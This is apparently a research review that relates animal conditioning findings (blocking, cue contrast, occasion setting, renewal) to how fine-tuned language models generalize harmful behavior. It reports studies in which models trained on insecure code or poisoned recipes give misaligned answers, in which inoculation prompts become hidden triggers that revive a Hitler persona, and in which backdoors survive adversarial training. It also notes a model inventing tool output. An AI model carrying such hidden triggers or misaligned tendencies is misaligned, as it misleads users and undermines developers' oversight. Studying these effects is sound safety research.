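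Blocking depends on the order of training. Leon Kamin (1969) gave rats a shock after one stimulus until they had learned that it predicted the shock. He then added a second stimulus and gave the same shock after the pair. The rats learned very little about the second stimulus, even though a shock always followed it. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the first stimulus already has a strength of about 1, so the error on trials with the pair is about 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 and the second stimulus gains almost no strength.

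Vom Saal found blocking in pigeons that pecked for food. The birds learned to peck when a tone came with a pale red key and to stop when a noise came with a pale green key. The sounds controlled pecking less in pigeons that had already learned to use the colors than in pigeons with no earlier training. Two further groups helped rule out simpler explanations, such as that any earlier training would have this effect. When vom Saal reversed the design, with sounds first and colors later, the results again suggested blocking but were not conclusive.

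According to Pearce and Hall (1980), Kamin explained blocking by proposing that a reinforcer has no effect when a cue that already fully predicts it is present. Nicholas Mackintosh argued instead that animals stop paying attention to cues that predict the reinforcer no better than the other cues presented with them. Pearce and Bouton find evidence for both ideas and conclude that blocking probably has several causes.

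Even for animals, the Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't account for all the results. It predicts that on the first trial with a pair of new cues, each cue will gain as much strength as it would have alone, because both strengths start at zero. But Mackintosh found overshadowing after a single trial. The rule also has no formal way to explain latent inhibition, in which animals learn more slowly about a stimulus that has often appeared with no consequence.

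### Why contrast narrows a response

Cue competition may explain why, in Jenkins and Harrison's experiment, training with silence as the S− made pigeons respond differently to different pitches. The chamber and the key are present whenever the tone sounds, and together they form a background that can also gain strength.

Suppose the tone and the background are equally salient and food is available only while both are present. Each ends training with a strength of 0.5. A new tone that shares nothing with the trained one is still played against the same background, so it produces half the full response.

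When trials with the background alone and no food alternate with the reinforced trials, each background trial lowers the background's strength. On the next reinforced trial, the total is below 1, so both cues gain a little strength, but only the background loses strength again afterwards. With αβ at 0.2, the strengths change as follows.

| Added trials of each kind | Trained tone | Background | Response to trained tone with background | Response to new tone with background |
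|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

As the tone approaches 1 and the background approaches 0, the spread to the new tone disappears. This training included no other tone. The pigeon only had to learn that the background alone brings no food.

Real tones do have something in common, since all of them are sounds. Filip de Duarte (1977), in *Effect of number and location of negative trials on a feature positive*, makes a similar distinction, in which the response to a new tone depends partly on its similarity to the trained tone and partly on features of the situation. Suppose the background, the presence of a sound and the particular pitch are equally salient features during training. Without an S−, each feature ends with a strength of one third, and a tone at a very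 different pitch gets 0.67 of the response. With silence as the S−, the background falls to 0 and the other two end at 0.5, so the new tone gets 0.5. If the S− is another tone, it weakens the "sound" feature as well as the background, and a third, distant tone gets 0.4. Jenkins and Harrison's three gradients became steeper in the same order.

But their gradient without an S− was much flatter than these numbers imply. A very salient background could explain this. The lit key is a good candidate, because the tone gradient in Rudolph and Van Houten's 1977 experiment was shallow with the key lit and steeper in the dark. In an invented example where the tone and the rest of the background are equally salient and the keylight is three times as salient as either, the tone ends at only 0.2 and a new tone gets 0.8 of the response. Without the light, the new tone gets 0.5.

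The same thing happens with a current of air. In Van Houten and Rudolph (1972), *The Development of Stimulus Control With and Without a Lighted Key*, pigeons pecked for food while air blew from behind the key. After ten days, birds trained in total darkness had sharp gradients for air speed. Birds trained with a lit key, or with an unlit key and a lamp in the chamber, had shallow ones. None of these birds had an S−. In a second experiment, pigeons learned to tell two air speeds apart faster in the dark.

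Cue competition suggests one reason why harmful behavior could spread when fine-tuning includes no contrast examples. Each training step strengthens the link between the harmful answer and everything in the prompt, including a chat format that thousands of harmless conversations share. Harmless examples in that format would weaken the format's contribution to the harmful answer. This is only a suggestion, because a language model may not divide its prompts into separate cues as the arithmetic does.

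### When the contrast comes in a separate block

The timing of the unreinforced background trials also matters. If they all come in one block at the end, the background falls from 0.5 to 0, but the tone stays at 0.5 because no reinforced trials remain to raise it. The rule still predicts a steeper relative gradient, but with a weaker peak.

Experiments have given different results on whether a single block of extinction at one stimulus sharpens the generalization gradient. Filip de Duarte describes one by Honig, Thomas and Guttman, who trained pigeons to peck at a 550-nanometer light and then gave half of them one session without food at 570 nanometers. Pecking fell at every color, by as large a percentage at 550 as at 570. Further training that mixed the two colors did sharpen the gradient. Yarczower later found some sharpening after a single block, and suggested that extinction had been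 more complete in his pigeons.

When S− trials come in a block, the animal can also use the absence of food as a cue. Yarczower and Switalski trained goldfish to nose a key for food when it was lit at 550 nanometers (S+) but not at 590 nanometers (S−). In each session, one group had 20 reinforced trials followed by 20 unreinforced ones. This group made 62 percent of its S− responses in the first five unreinforced trials, compared with the 25 percent expected from an even spread. The fish seemed to stop more because food had stopped coming than because the color had changed. In a second group, which had the two kinds of trial mixed, the figure was 25 percent. Only this second group showed a significant overall sharpening of the generalization gradient compared with fish that had no S−.

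### A cue that works like a switch

So far each cue has pushed the response up or down by itself. Sometimes a cue instead determines whether another cue works. Suppose that a tone brings food only when a light has come on before it. A rat could learn this in three ways:

- It could connect the light with food and treat the tone as irrelevant.
- It could treat the light and tone together as a single pattern that brings food. Psychologists call this configural learning.
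- It could connect the tone with food and use the light to tell when that connection holds. The light is then an occasion setter.

Robert Ross and Peter Holland (1981) found a way to see which cue a rat connects with food. Rats that expect food after a light rear up on their hind legs, while rats that expect it after a tone make short, rapid jerks of the head. Fraser and Holland (2019), in *Occasion Setting*, report that when the light and tone came on together before food, and the tone alone brought nothing, the rats reared during the pair. They had connected only the light with food, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts. When the light came first and the tone followed, the rats still reared to the light, but they also jerked their heads during the tone, though only if the light had come before it.

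Extinction also affects an occasion setter differently from an ordinary cue. If rats see the light alone many times without food, they stop rearing. This also greatly reduces their response to the light and tone together if the two were trained that way, but if the light came first in training, the head jerks to the tone continue as before. In that case, the light has lost its own connection with food but still switches on the response to the tone. Some experiments with other procedures have not found this immunity to extinction.

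A similar test works for a light that signals when the tone will *not* bring food. After training, the experimenter pairs the light with food. If the light and tone came on together in training, rats now respond more to the two together than to either alone. If the light came on before the tone, it still suppresses the response to the tone, even though rats now respond to the light itself.

A switch should also affect only its own connection. Holland's laboratory repeatedly found that an occasion setter had little or no effect on a cue the rats had learned about separately, but often did affect a cue that had been trained with a different occasion setter. Charlotte Bonardi has found less of this transfer, and the reason for the difference is unknown. Either way, an occasion setter affects a narrower range of cues than a cue that simply adds strength, though it is not always limited to the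 cue it was trained with.

Animals are more likely to learn that one cue switches another on when something sets the two cues apart, such as a gap in time or a difference between sight and sound. Loudness can also matter, since rats given a light and tone together used the light as an occasion setter if the tone was very loud, but associated the light directly with food if the tone was quieter.

Occasion setting also usually requires that the tone's outcome differ with and without the light. Most studies that reinforced every pairing of light and tone, and never presented the tone alone without food, found no occasion setting. Holland also found none when the tone brought food half the time, whether or not the light was present. In those experiments the light didn't help predict when the tone would bring food, so an animal had no reason to use it.

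*Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value* notes that a context may add its own strength to that of a weak cue, or may settle what an ambiguous cue means. Fraser and Holland cite experiments for both. So a researcher who sees a response only in one chamber can't tell from that alone which kind of control the chamber has.

### Why a switch differs from a sum

Here A is the tone and X is the light. Training reinforces A when it appears with X but not when it appears alone. If a learner can only add the strengths of the cues, it gives X a strength of 1 and A a strength of 0, so it has learned "respond to X". It behaves correctly in training, and only new tests can distinguish this rule from "respond to A only with X".

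John Pearce's configural theory gives a third set of predictions. In this theory the whole pattern has its own strength, which spreads to other patterns in proportion to their similarity. For patterns P and P′, the similarity is

S = N_C² / (N_P × N_P′),

where N_P and N_P′ are the numbers of elements in the two patterns and N_C is the number they share. The similarity of A to the pair AX is therefore 1²/(1 × 2) = 0.5. After training, AX has a strength of 1.33 and A a strength of −0.67. The response to AX is 1.33 − 0.5 × 0.67 = 1, and the response to A is −0.67 + 0.5 × 1.33 = 0, as the training requires.

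The table compares predictions for three tests. Y is a different cue that the animal has separately learned to respond to, with a strength of 1. The last column assumes a switch that has no strength of its own and works only on A.

| Test | Adding strengths | Whole patterns | Pure switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A with X, after extinction of X alone | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Y with X | 2 | 0.83 | 1 |

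When the cues came on together, the behavior of Ross and Holland's rats roughly matched the first column. When the light came first, their head jerks fit the last column better, but their rearing showed that the light had also gained some strength of its own.

Some tasks are impossible for any learner that only adds. Suppose a rat gets food for A with X and for B with Y, but not for A with Y or B with X. Whatever the four strengths are,

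(A + X) + (B + Y) = (A + Y) + (B + X).

The two food pairs therefore cannot both have higher totals than the other two pairs. Changing the amount of training or the rat's response threshold makes no difference. The learner needs something that represents the combination, such as the extra pair feature in the food allergy problem.

Even with such a feature, adding strengths leads to wrong predictions. Pearce and Bouton describe an experiment by Redhead and Pearce in which pigeons got food after A alone and after B and C together, but not after all three together. Adding strengths predicts a stronger response to BC than to A, so BC should be easier than A to tell from ABC. The pigeons found BC harder, as Pearce's theory predicts, because BC resembles ABC more closely than A does. Tests with new combinations of familiar cues have sometimes supported adding strengths and sometimes supported treating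 each combination as a whole pattern. Pearce's theory also has trouble explaining why occasion setting works better when the cues differ, because similar cues should be easier to treat as one pattern.

A network with hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output, can learn both to add the effects of cues and to let one cue switch another's effect on or off. Pearce and Bouton mention a model by Schmajuk and colleagues in which a target cue promotes the response through a direct connection and inhibits it through a hidden unit. The occasion setter raises or lowers the hidden unit's activity. This shows that a network can contain a switch, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would produce one.

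A language model's tendency to behave a certain way only in some contexts could likewise come from a switch or from a sum. Suppose a harmful answer to some question has log-odds of −6, a probability of 0.2 percent, and a cue in the prompt simply adds 5. The probability rises to 27 percent, which looks like a switch. A researcher could tell the two apart by trying the cue with many other questions. A sum would shift the log-odds by the same amount for every question, while a switch would shift them only for some.

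### Presence is easier to learn than absence

Animals learn more easily that a feature signals food than that it signals no food, which is called the feature-positive effect. Jenkins and Sainsbury described it in pigeons in 1969, using two displays that differed only in a small mark. When the mark was on the display that brought food, the pigeons learned to peck only at that display. When it was on the display without food, many kept pecking at both. The two problems contain equal information, since in each the presence or absence of the mark fully predicts whether food will come.

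The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts part of this effect. A mark that signals food gains strength from the first reinforced trial. A mark that signals no food can't acquire the negative strength it needs until the rest of the display has begun to predict food. If αβ is 0.2 and the displays alternate, the predicted responses to the two displays differ by 0.71 after ten trials with each when the mark signals food, and by 0.54 when it signals no food. The rule also predicts that the slower group will eventually catch up, so it doesn't explain pigeons that hardly learn at all.

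Jenkins and Sainsbury's explanation depends on where the bird pecks. When the mark signals food, pecks at the mark always have a chance of being rewarded, whereas pecks at the parts both displays share often go unrewarded. The pigeon therefore comes to peck the mark, and has nothing to peck on the display without it. When the mark signals no food, the pigeon moves its pecks from the mark to the shared parts, and food on the unmarked display reinforces those pecks.

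Filip de Duarte tracked this shift toward the mark in pigeons whose mark signaled food. The birds directed more of their pecks at it when unreinforced trials came just before reinforced ones in the same session. Training was less effective when a break between sessions separated the unreinforced trials from the reinforced ones, especially when the mark was a star, which the pigeons liked less than a dot. With a star and a break, even the longest block of unreinforced trials failed to bring their pecking under the star's control.

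A network that learns from prediction errors could also be slow to learn what a feature's absence means. But Jenkins and Sainsbury's explanation depends on pigeons moving their pecks around a display, which has no obvious counterpart in fine-tuning, so the feature-positive effect may well be weaker in networks.

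## What contrasting examples do to language models

Real training data is usually more mixed than the insecure code that Betley's team used, and adding ordinary examples is an obvious way to try to keep a bad behavior from spreading. Jenkins and Harrison's results give some reason for optimism, since using silence as an S− was enough to make pigeons' pecking depend on pitch. Dubiński and colleagues tried two kinds of contrast examples, and both removed most of the misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. However, the models still gave misaligned answers when the questions resembled the harmful data.

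### Poisonous fish recipes

In the first training set, every recipe for fish or seafood included something dangerous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the set. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the trained models Betley's eight questions, along with versions that mentioned fish or the sea, and excluded answers that were recipes. The table gives the misalignment rates on three of the questions for GPT-4o trained with 20 percent poisonous recipes.

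| Topic of the question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner party) |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |

None of these questions was a request for a recipe, so the harm had spread to new subjects, but only where fish or the sea came up. The rates are low, and with 100 answers to each question, 1.4 percent is very few answers.

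The result was less clear-cut for GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even when 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous, and more as that share rose. One possible reason is that all the safe examples were recipes too, so they showed the model how to answer a request for help cooking pork but not an ordinary message such as one from someone who is bored.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

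In the second experiment, the contrast examples did cover everyday conversation. The training data was the mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat mentioned earlier, with insecure code making up from 0 to 100 percent. Dubiński and colleagues tested each model with and without the coding prompt, which asks for answers formatted as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
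|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Other reminders of code, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different developer, showed the same pattern. When its harmful data was bad security advice instead of code, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner. Any user might type such a request.

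The ordinary chat steepened the generalization gradient, lowering the rate of misaligned answers much further on plain questions than on questions that evoked coding. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone had given misaligned answers to 20 percent of plain questions and 65 percent of questions that evoked coding, a difference of about 2.0 in log-odds. In the model trained on 20 percent insecure code, the difference was at least 4.3. The two comparisons may have used different coding prompts, so the direction of the change matters more than its exact size.

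Cue competition is one interpretation. The chat format corresponds to the background and code to the tone, so training on examples of harmless chat would leave harmful answers associated mainly with code.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule also suggests why a little ordinary chat has a large effect. With the settings used earlier, ten trials with the background alone lower its strength from 0.50 to 0.17, whether each follows one reinforced trial or nine. This suggests that the number of contrast examples matters more than their share, which would explain why 10 percent ordinary chat kept GPT-4o's rate on plain questions below 0.4 percent.

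Other results fit the interpretation badly. If code took all the credit, its effect should be near full strength in every mixture, but the rate under the coding prompt rose, on average, with the share of insecure code. On some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. On others, such as one that offers to grant the model a single wish, harmful answers appeared abruptly above some threshold. To check that the peaks and troughs were not noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three proportions, and the confidence intervals for peak and trough did not overlap. Competition between two cues for credit would not produce a peak at an intermediate share. The similar results in pigeons and models are therefore not good evidence that they share a learning rule.

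The contrast examples also confined the harm to certain prompts, but not to one topic. Under the coding prompt, the models still gave bad answers about marriage, money and politics. The KL penalty described earlier confined bad advice to medicine, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether the penalty leaves a hidden trigger of this kind.

Such triggers resemble the backdoors that researchers sometimes plant in models on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues (2024) survived even adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behavior.

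### Contrast within a single format

Ordinary training data can unintentionally tie a behavior to a format. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several such cases in Tülu 3, a model with public training data. That data comes in blocks, each written for one purpose and often in its own style.

One block of about 11,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them asked about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. In that block, the answer to this kind of question was always a denial, so the model could learn to respond to the question format and ignore the facts.

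Murray and colleagues then trained models on different numbers of true questions in the same format, with correct answers. The models rejected fewer true facts but still rejected more than 90 percent of the false ones. The true questions are a very close S−, because they differ from the false ones only in whether the invention is real. The models could evidently distinguish the two, and the added examples trained them to use that distinction.

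In another block, 23 percent of the math prompts contained LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other math data. Many of the answers in that block called a Python tool that Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to new math questions without changing their content, the model called the tool 50 percent more often, made up the tool's output, and got more answers wrong. In a similar test, they gave logic questions the style of a block that asks for one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. The comparison model, Qwen2-7B, changed very little.

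Models in public use had similar faults. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials and "Can 2+5=7?" in none. An automated search found many more examples in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Because the search targeted failures, its counts don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them. Murray and colleagues had traced Tülu 3's faults to training data, but they could not do this for the public models. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models made the failures much rarer.

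A response tied to a particular format can weaken when the context changes, even if the new context seems to encourage it. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges showed an assistant rejecting inventions. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give this response to a short question standing alone, and that any earlier text made the situation different from the one it had learned.

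### Inoculation and competition for credit

Developers can also deliberately add a cue to the harmful examples. In inoculation prompting, as Anthropic describes it, training prompts explicitly request the unwanted behavior, and the request is absent when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with two harmless traits in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English but still in capitals.

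Cue competition may explain this. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so a Spanish answer produces little error, and the model learns little association between Spanish and the rest of the prompt. This resembles blocking. The instruction doesn't predict capitals, so they produce a large error, and the model learns to associate them with everything in the prompt.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula with the same structure. Suppose that p₀ is the probability of an answer under a neutral prompt, p₁ its probability with the added instruction, and q the probability that training aims for. Leaving out a scaling factor, the amount still to be learned is

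log(q/p₁) = log(q/p₀) − log(p₁/p₀).

In an invented example, p₀ = 0.01, p₁ = 0.6 and q = 0.9. Without the instruction, the model has 4.50 units to learn. The instruction accounts for 4.09 of them, leaving 0.41. The Rescorla–Wagner rule likewise uses the difference between what happened and what the cues already predicted.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* calls this "explaining away in input space", a term from probability theory. Dubiński and colleagues also use the term "explaining away" and do not mention blocking or overshadowing, so the comparison with conditioning is this report's interpretation. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) reports blocking in linear transformers, a simplified relative of the networks behind language models, but it tests how they associate cues and outcomes in sequence, not inoculation.

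Under the conditioning account, a system prompt that has nothing to do with the behavior can't block learning, but it can still overshadow other cues by appearing in every training example. The behavior would then become partly tied to the prompt and would weaken whenever the prompt was missing.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that in some experiments, a fixed but irrelevant prompt during training partly or fully suppressed traits when the prompt was absent. A fixed inoculation prompt also tended to suppress the traits they wanted to keep. In one case, they trained a model to be playful and to speak French, inoculating only against playfulness, and both traits faded. When they used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that no single wording could gain much strength, most of the French came back and playfulness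 rose only slightly. In most of their other experiments, rewording the prompt brought back the unwanted trait as well. The effects varied a lot between tasks, and with Spanish and capitals as the traits, irrelevant prompts even made them spread further. Each result came from a single training run.

Overshadowing can't fully explain why inoculation prompts work, however. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares prompts that request the bad behavior with placebo prompts and finds that the requests protect better against emergent misalignment. Strong requests reduced it from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. If training had merely tied the behavior to the prompt, the prompt should have brought all of it back.

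A member of the project behind a related online post, *Inoculation prompting*, proposes in a comment that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the behavior shown in the training examples. If so, training should not strengthen a bad persona. This corresponds to a negative error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which weakens every cue present.

### Prompts that bring the behavior back

If training links the behavior to the inoculation prompt, that prompt should later elicit the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with answers that make a model adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Ninety training answers matched facts about his life, such as a fondness for Wagner, each with an unusual formatting instruction. When given that instruction, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time.

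Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs when the models were tested without a system prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues put the prompt back, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. The same prompt had reduced that rate to zero in models trained without inoculation, so it must have become a trigger during training.

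When the prompt appeared without the formatting instruction, the models behaved normally. The prompt may therefore act like an occasion setter for the formatting, though two cues whose effects add up could produce the same pattern if neither is strong enough by itself.

Some prompts with a different meaning also brought the persona back, including one that gives the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the persona up to 90 percent of the time in some models and never in others. This is weak evidence of a new trigger, because the same prompt raised the rate to 69 percent even without inoculation.

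Prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt also triggered misaligned answers in other experiments. Models trained on Betley's flawed code for a security course had seemed safe. Dubiński and colleagues put Betley's questions in a similar classroom setting, with a note that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1 percent, though GPT-4o's reached only 0.3 percent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculated models with prompts built around an invented word. Models often still gave misaligned answers when the prompt was negated or the word was replaced with English synonyms, but the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

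An opposite instruction shares most of its words with the original. In the food allergy experiment, people who generalized by shared features gave the wrong answer to the new pair, and a model that responds to shared words would make a similar mistake. But shared words are not the whole explanation, because some inoculated models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", even though their inoculation prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The truth-seeking prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

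*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that brought back more of the trained behavior produced internal states closer to those of the inoculated training context. Similarity of internal states predicted the behavior better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in two sizes of Qwen2.5, but the pattern looks much like a generalization gradient around the inoculation prompt.

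That gradient can be steep or shallow. In another version of the Hitler experiment, the inoculation prompt asked for a response that "a well-known 20th-century person might have given". The original prompt brought the persona back 90 percent of the time, and so did slight rewordings that kept its meaning. Deleting "well-known" or "20th-century" prevented it. The training answers were the same, so the choice of inoculation prompt affected how many other prompts could trigger the persona.

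### Training on the model's own answers

The formula for inoculation implies that a model has less to learn when the instruction already makes the training answers likely. Training a model on its own answers under that instruction, which is called on-policy training, should therefore change it less than training it on another model's answers.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the idea by training models on trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. In the inoculation prompt, they asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest answers to everything else. They then asked the trained models Betley's questions under the same prompt.

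| Model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.6% misaligned | 21.6% misaligned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1% misaligned | 18.4% misaligned |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1% misaligned | 16.1% misaligned |

Training the models on their own responses (on-policy training) helped two of them and hardly affected the third. For GPT-4.1, it also removed all misaligned answers under the opposite prompt. In separate experiments with insecure code and bad security advice for a class, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under the classroom cue after on-policy training.

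A finer comparison supports the idea more consistently. Dubiński and colleagues collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them into five levels by how improbable they were for the model being trained. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.2 percent misaligned answers after training on the most probable level and 8.7 percent after training on the fourth. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2.7 to 15.8 percent. DeepSeek models trained without the prompt but tested with it gave at least 17.9 percent misaligned answers at every level. Inoculation therefore reduced the harmful behavior DeepSeek learned overall, even though some of what remained depended on the prompt.

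Including reasoning in the training data can help too. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers that Qwen3-32B had written after reasoning. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1 percent when the training data included the reasoning and 6.3 percent when it contained only the final answers. They suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answers, such as the user wanting them. But when they trained Qwen3-32B on DeepSeek's reasoning, the rate was still 17.0 percent.

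These results may partly explain why inoculation looks better in large-scale training. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in reinforcement learning, where the model learned from its own answers and reasoning. But the researchers tested the model without the inoculation prompt, so they would have missed much of any harm that depended on it.

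### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

Developers sometimes want to remove a cue's influence altogether. Language models often change a correct answer when a user says something like "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training is meant to prevent this by teaching a model to answer the same way with and without the hint.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of consistency training on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four made the models follow wrong hints less often, but the models also followed correct hints less. On questions a model got wrong without a hint, a hint toward the right answer lost about as much influence as a hint toward another wrong answer.

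A model can satisfy every version of the training method by ignoring hints. About 80 percent of the training hints were wrong. Even when a hint was right, the most common version trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the hint, and that answer was often wrong.

Gupta and colleagues therefore tried training targets that depended on whether the hint was right. In one version, the target was the correct answer whenever the hint pointed to it. The models kept more of their response to correct hints, but also to wrong ones. Contrast alone was not enough, perhaps because "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong. A model can distinguish the two only if it has some information about the answer, and correct hints are most useful when it lacks that information. Tülu 3's task was easier because the model could already identify the inventor of the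 lightning rod. Selective training may still be possible, since Gupta and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning experiment in which hints were right half the time and the trained models still performed well when the hint was right.

What the models learned also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. Placing the training hints at four different positions made the most common method work for hints at the end too, though in Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the front.

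Consistency training also weakened the effect of hints on answers without removing the mechanism behind it. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads, components that move information from one part of the prompt to another, carry the hint to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they had without a hint, which corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors caused by hints. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent.

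### Graded contrast and peak shift

None of these studies varied how close the contrast examples were to the harmful ones while keeping everything else the same. The safe recipes were much closer to the poisonous ones than ordinary chat was to insecure code, but the two experiments also differed in their harmful data and test questions. We therefore can't tell from them whether a near S− narrows a language model's behavior more than a distant one does.

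Researchers could test this directly by training three models on the poisonous fish recipes, adding safe shellfish recipes for one, safe meat recipes for the second and gardening advice for the third. They could measure how far each added set is from the fish recipes in the original model's activations, as Li and colleagues did with their test prompts. Spence's theory predicts that the shellfish recipes would narrow the harmful behavior most. But if the model had trouble separating fish from shellfish, the shellfish recipes might narrow it less than the meat recipes, as very close tones may have worked less well for the mice.

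These studies did not test for peak shift either. A test would need S+ and S− to lie on a single scale. Suppose a model learns to give bad advice to users who say they are 40 and good advice to those who say they are 50. If peak shift occurs, the worst advice might go to users of 35, an age that never appeared in training. A model that had learned "the younger the user, the worse the advice" would instead give steadily worse advice down to the youngest ages. A comparison model trained only on the 40-year-olds would show whether the contrast examples had caused the shift. Researchers would also have to plot each model separately, since averaging across models could create a false peak, as averaging across people did in Lee, Hayes and Lovibond's experiment. If peak shift did occur, a developer who tested only the ages in the training data would underestimate how bad the advice could get.

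## How extinguished responses return in new settings

Contrast examples limit a behavior while a model is learning it, but a developer may notice the behavior only afterward and try to train it away. This loosely resembles extinction in animals. Pavlov saw an extinguished response partly recover with time alone. Since the late 1970s, Mark Bouton and others have found that a change of place can also bring one back.

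### Renewal in the original chamber

In 1979, Bouton and Robert Bolles used shocks in one chamber to make rats fear a signal, then extinguished the fear in another chamber by presenting the signal without shock. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, cite this as one of the experiments in which the fear returned both when the rats went back to the first chamber and when they encountered the signal in a third.

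Bouton and King (1983) added the comparison groups needed to interpret such results. Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues describe the design in *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*. All the rats heard a tone followed by shock in chamber A, until the tone reliably made them stop what they were doing. One group then heard the tone without shock in A, a second did so in an equally familiar chamber B, and a third had no extinction. Finally, all three groups heard the tone in A.

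Throughout extinction, the rats in B were as afraid of the tone as those in A, so moving them had not weakened what they had learned. The groups differed only in the final test, when rats showed very little fear after extinction in A but a great deal after extinction in B.

Accounts differ on how complete this recovery was. According to Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues, fear on the first test trial equaled that of rats that never had extinction. In *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues (2006) cite the same experiment as evidence that renewed responding stays below the level seen without extinction, and conclude that part of extinction may carry over between contexts. Both accounts could be right if the groups differed only on later trials.

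### Leaving the extinction context

In ABA renewal, a response trained in context A and extinguished in context B returns when tested in A. In fear experiments, however, the animal received the shocks in A, so A may be frightening in itself. Two other designs avoid this problem. In ABC renewal, the test takes place in a third context. In AAB renewal, training and extinction take place in the same context and the test in a different one. If the response returns in either design, leaving the extinction context must be enough to bring it back.

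AAB renewal was the last of the three forms of renewal to gain good support. Two earlier attempts in Bouton's laboratory had failed to show it, but one had only four rats in the relevant group because equipment broke down, and in the other, tests with another signal came between extinction and the renewal test.

Bouton and Ricker tried again with 16 rats that pressed a lever for food in two chambers, one smelling of vinegar and the other of Vicks VapoRub. In one chamber only, the lights went out for a minute and the darkness ended with a shock. Bouton and Ricker measured fear with the ratio

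x/(x + y),

where x is the number of presses during the minute of darkness and y the number in the minute before it. A rat that stops pressing altogether scores 0, and one that ignores the darkness scores 0.5. The average was 0.15 on the last shocked trial and 0.45 on the last day of extinction. When Bouton and Ricker then tested the rats in both chambers, darkness suppressed pressing more in the chamber where they had never experienced it as a signal.

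AAB renewal also occurred with a tone that signaled food. In a third experiment, some rats learned to fear a noise in chamber B and then had that fear extinguished there, so the two chambers had matching histories of shock. These rats showed about as much renewal as rats without this treatment, so a difference in how frightening the chambers were is unlikely to explain the effect. In all three experiments the effect was clearest at the start of the test, so averaging over a long test could hide it.

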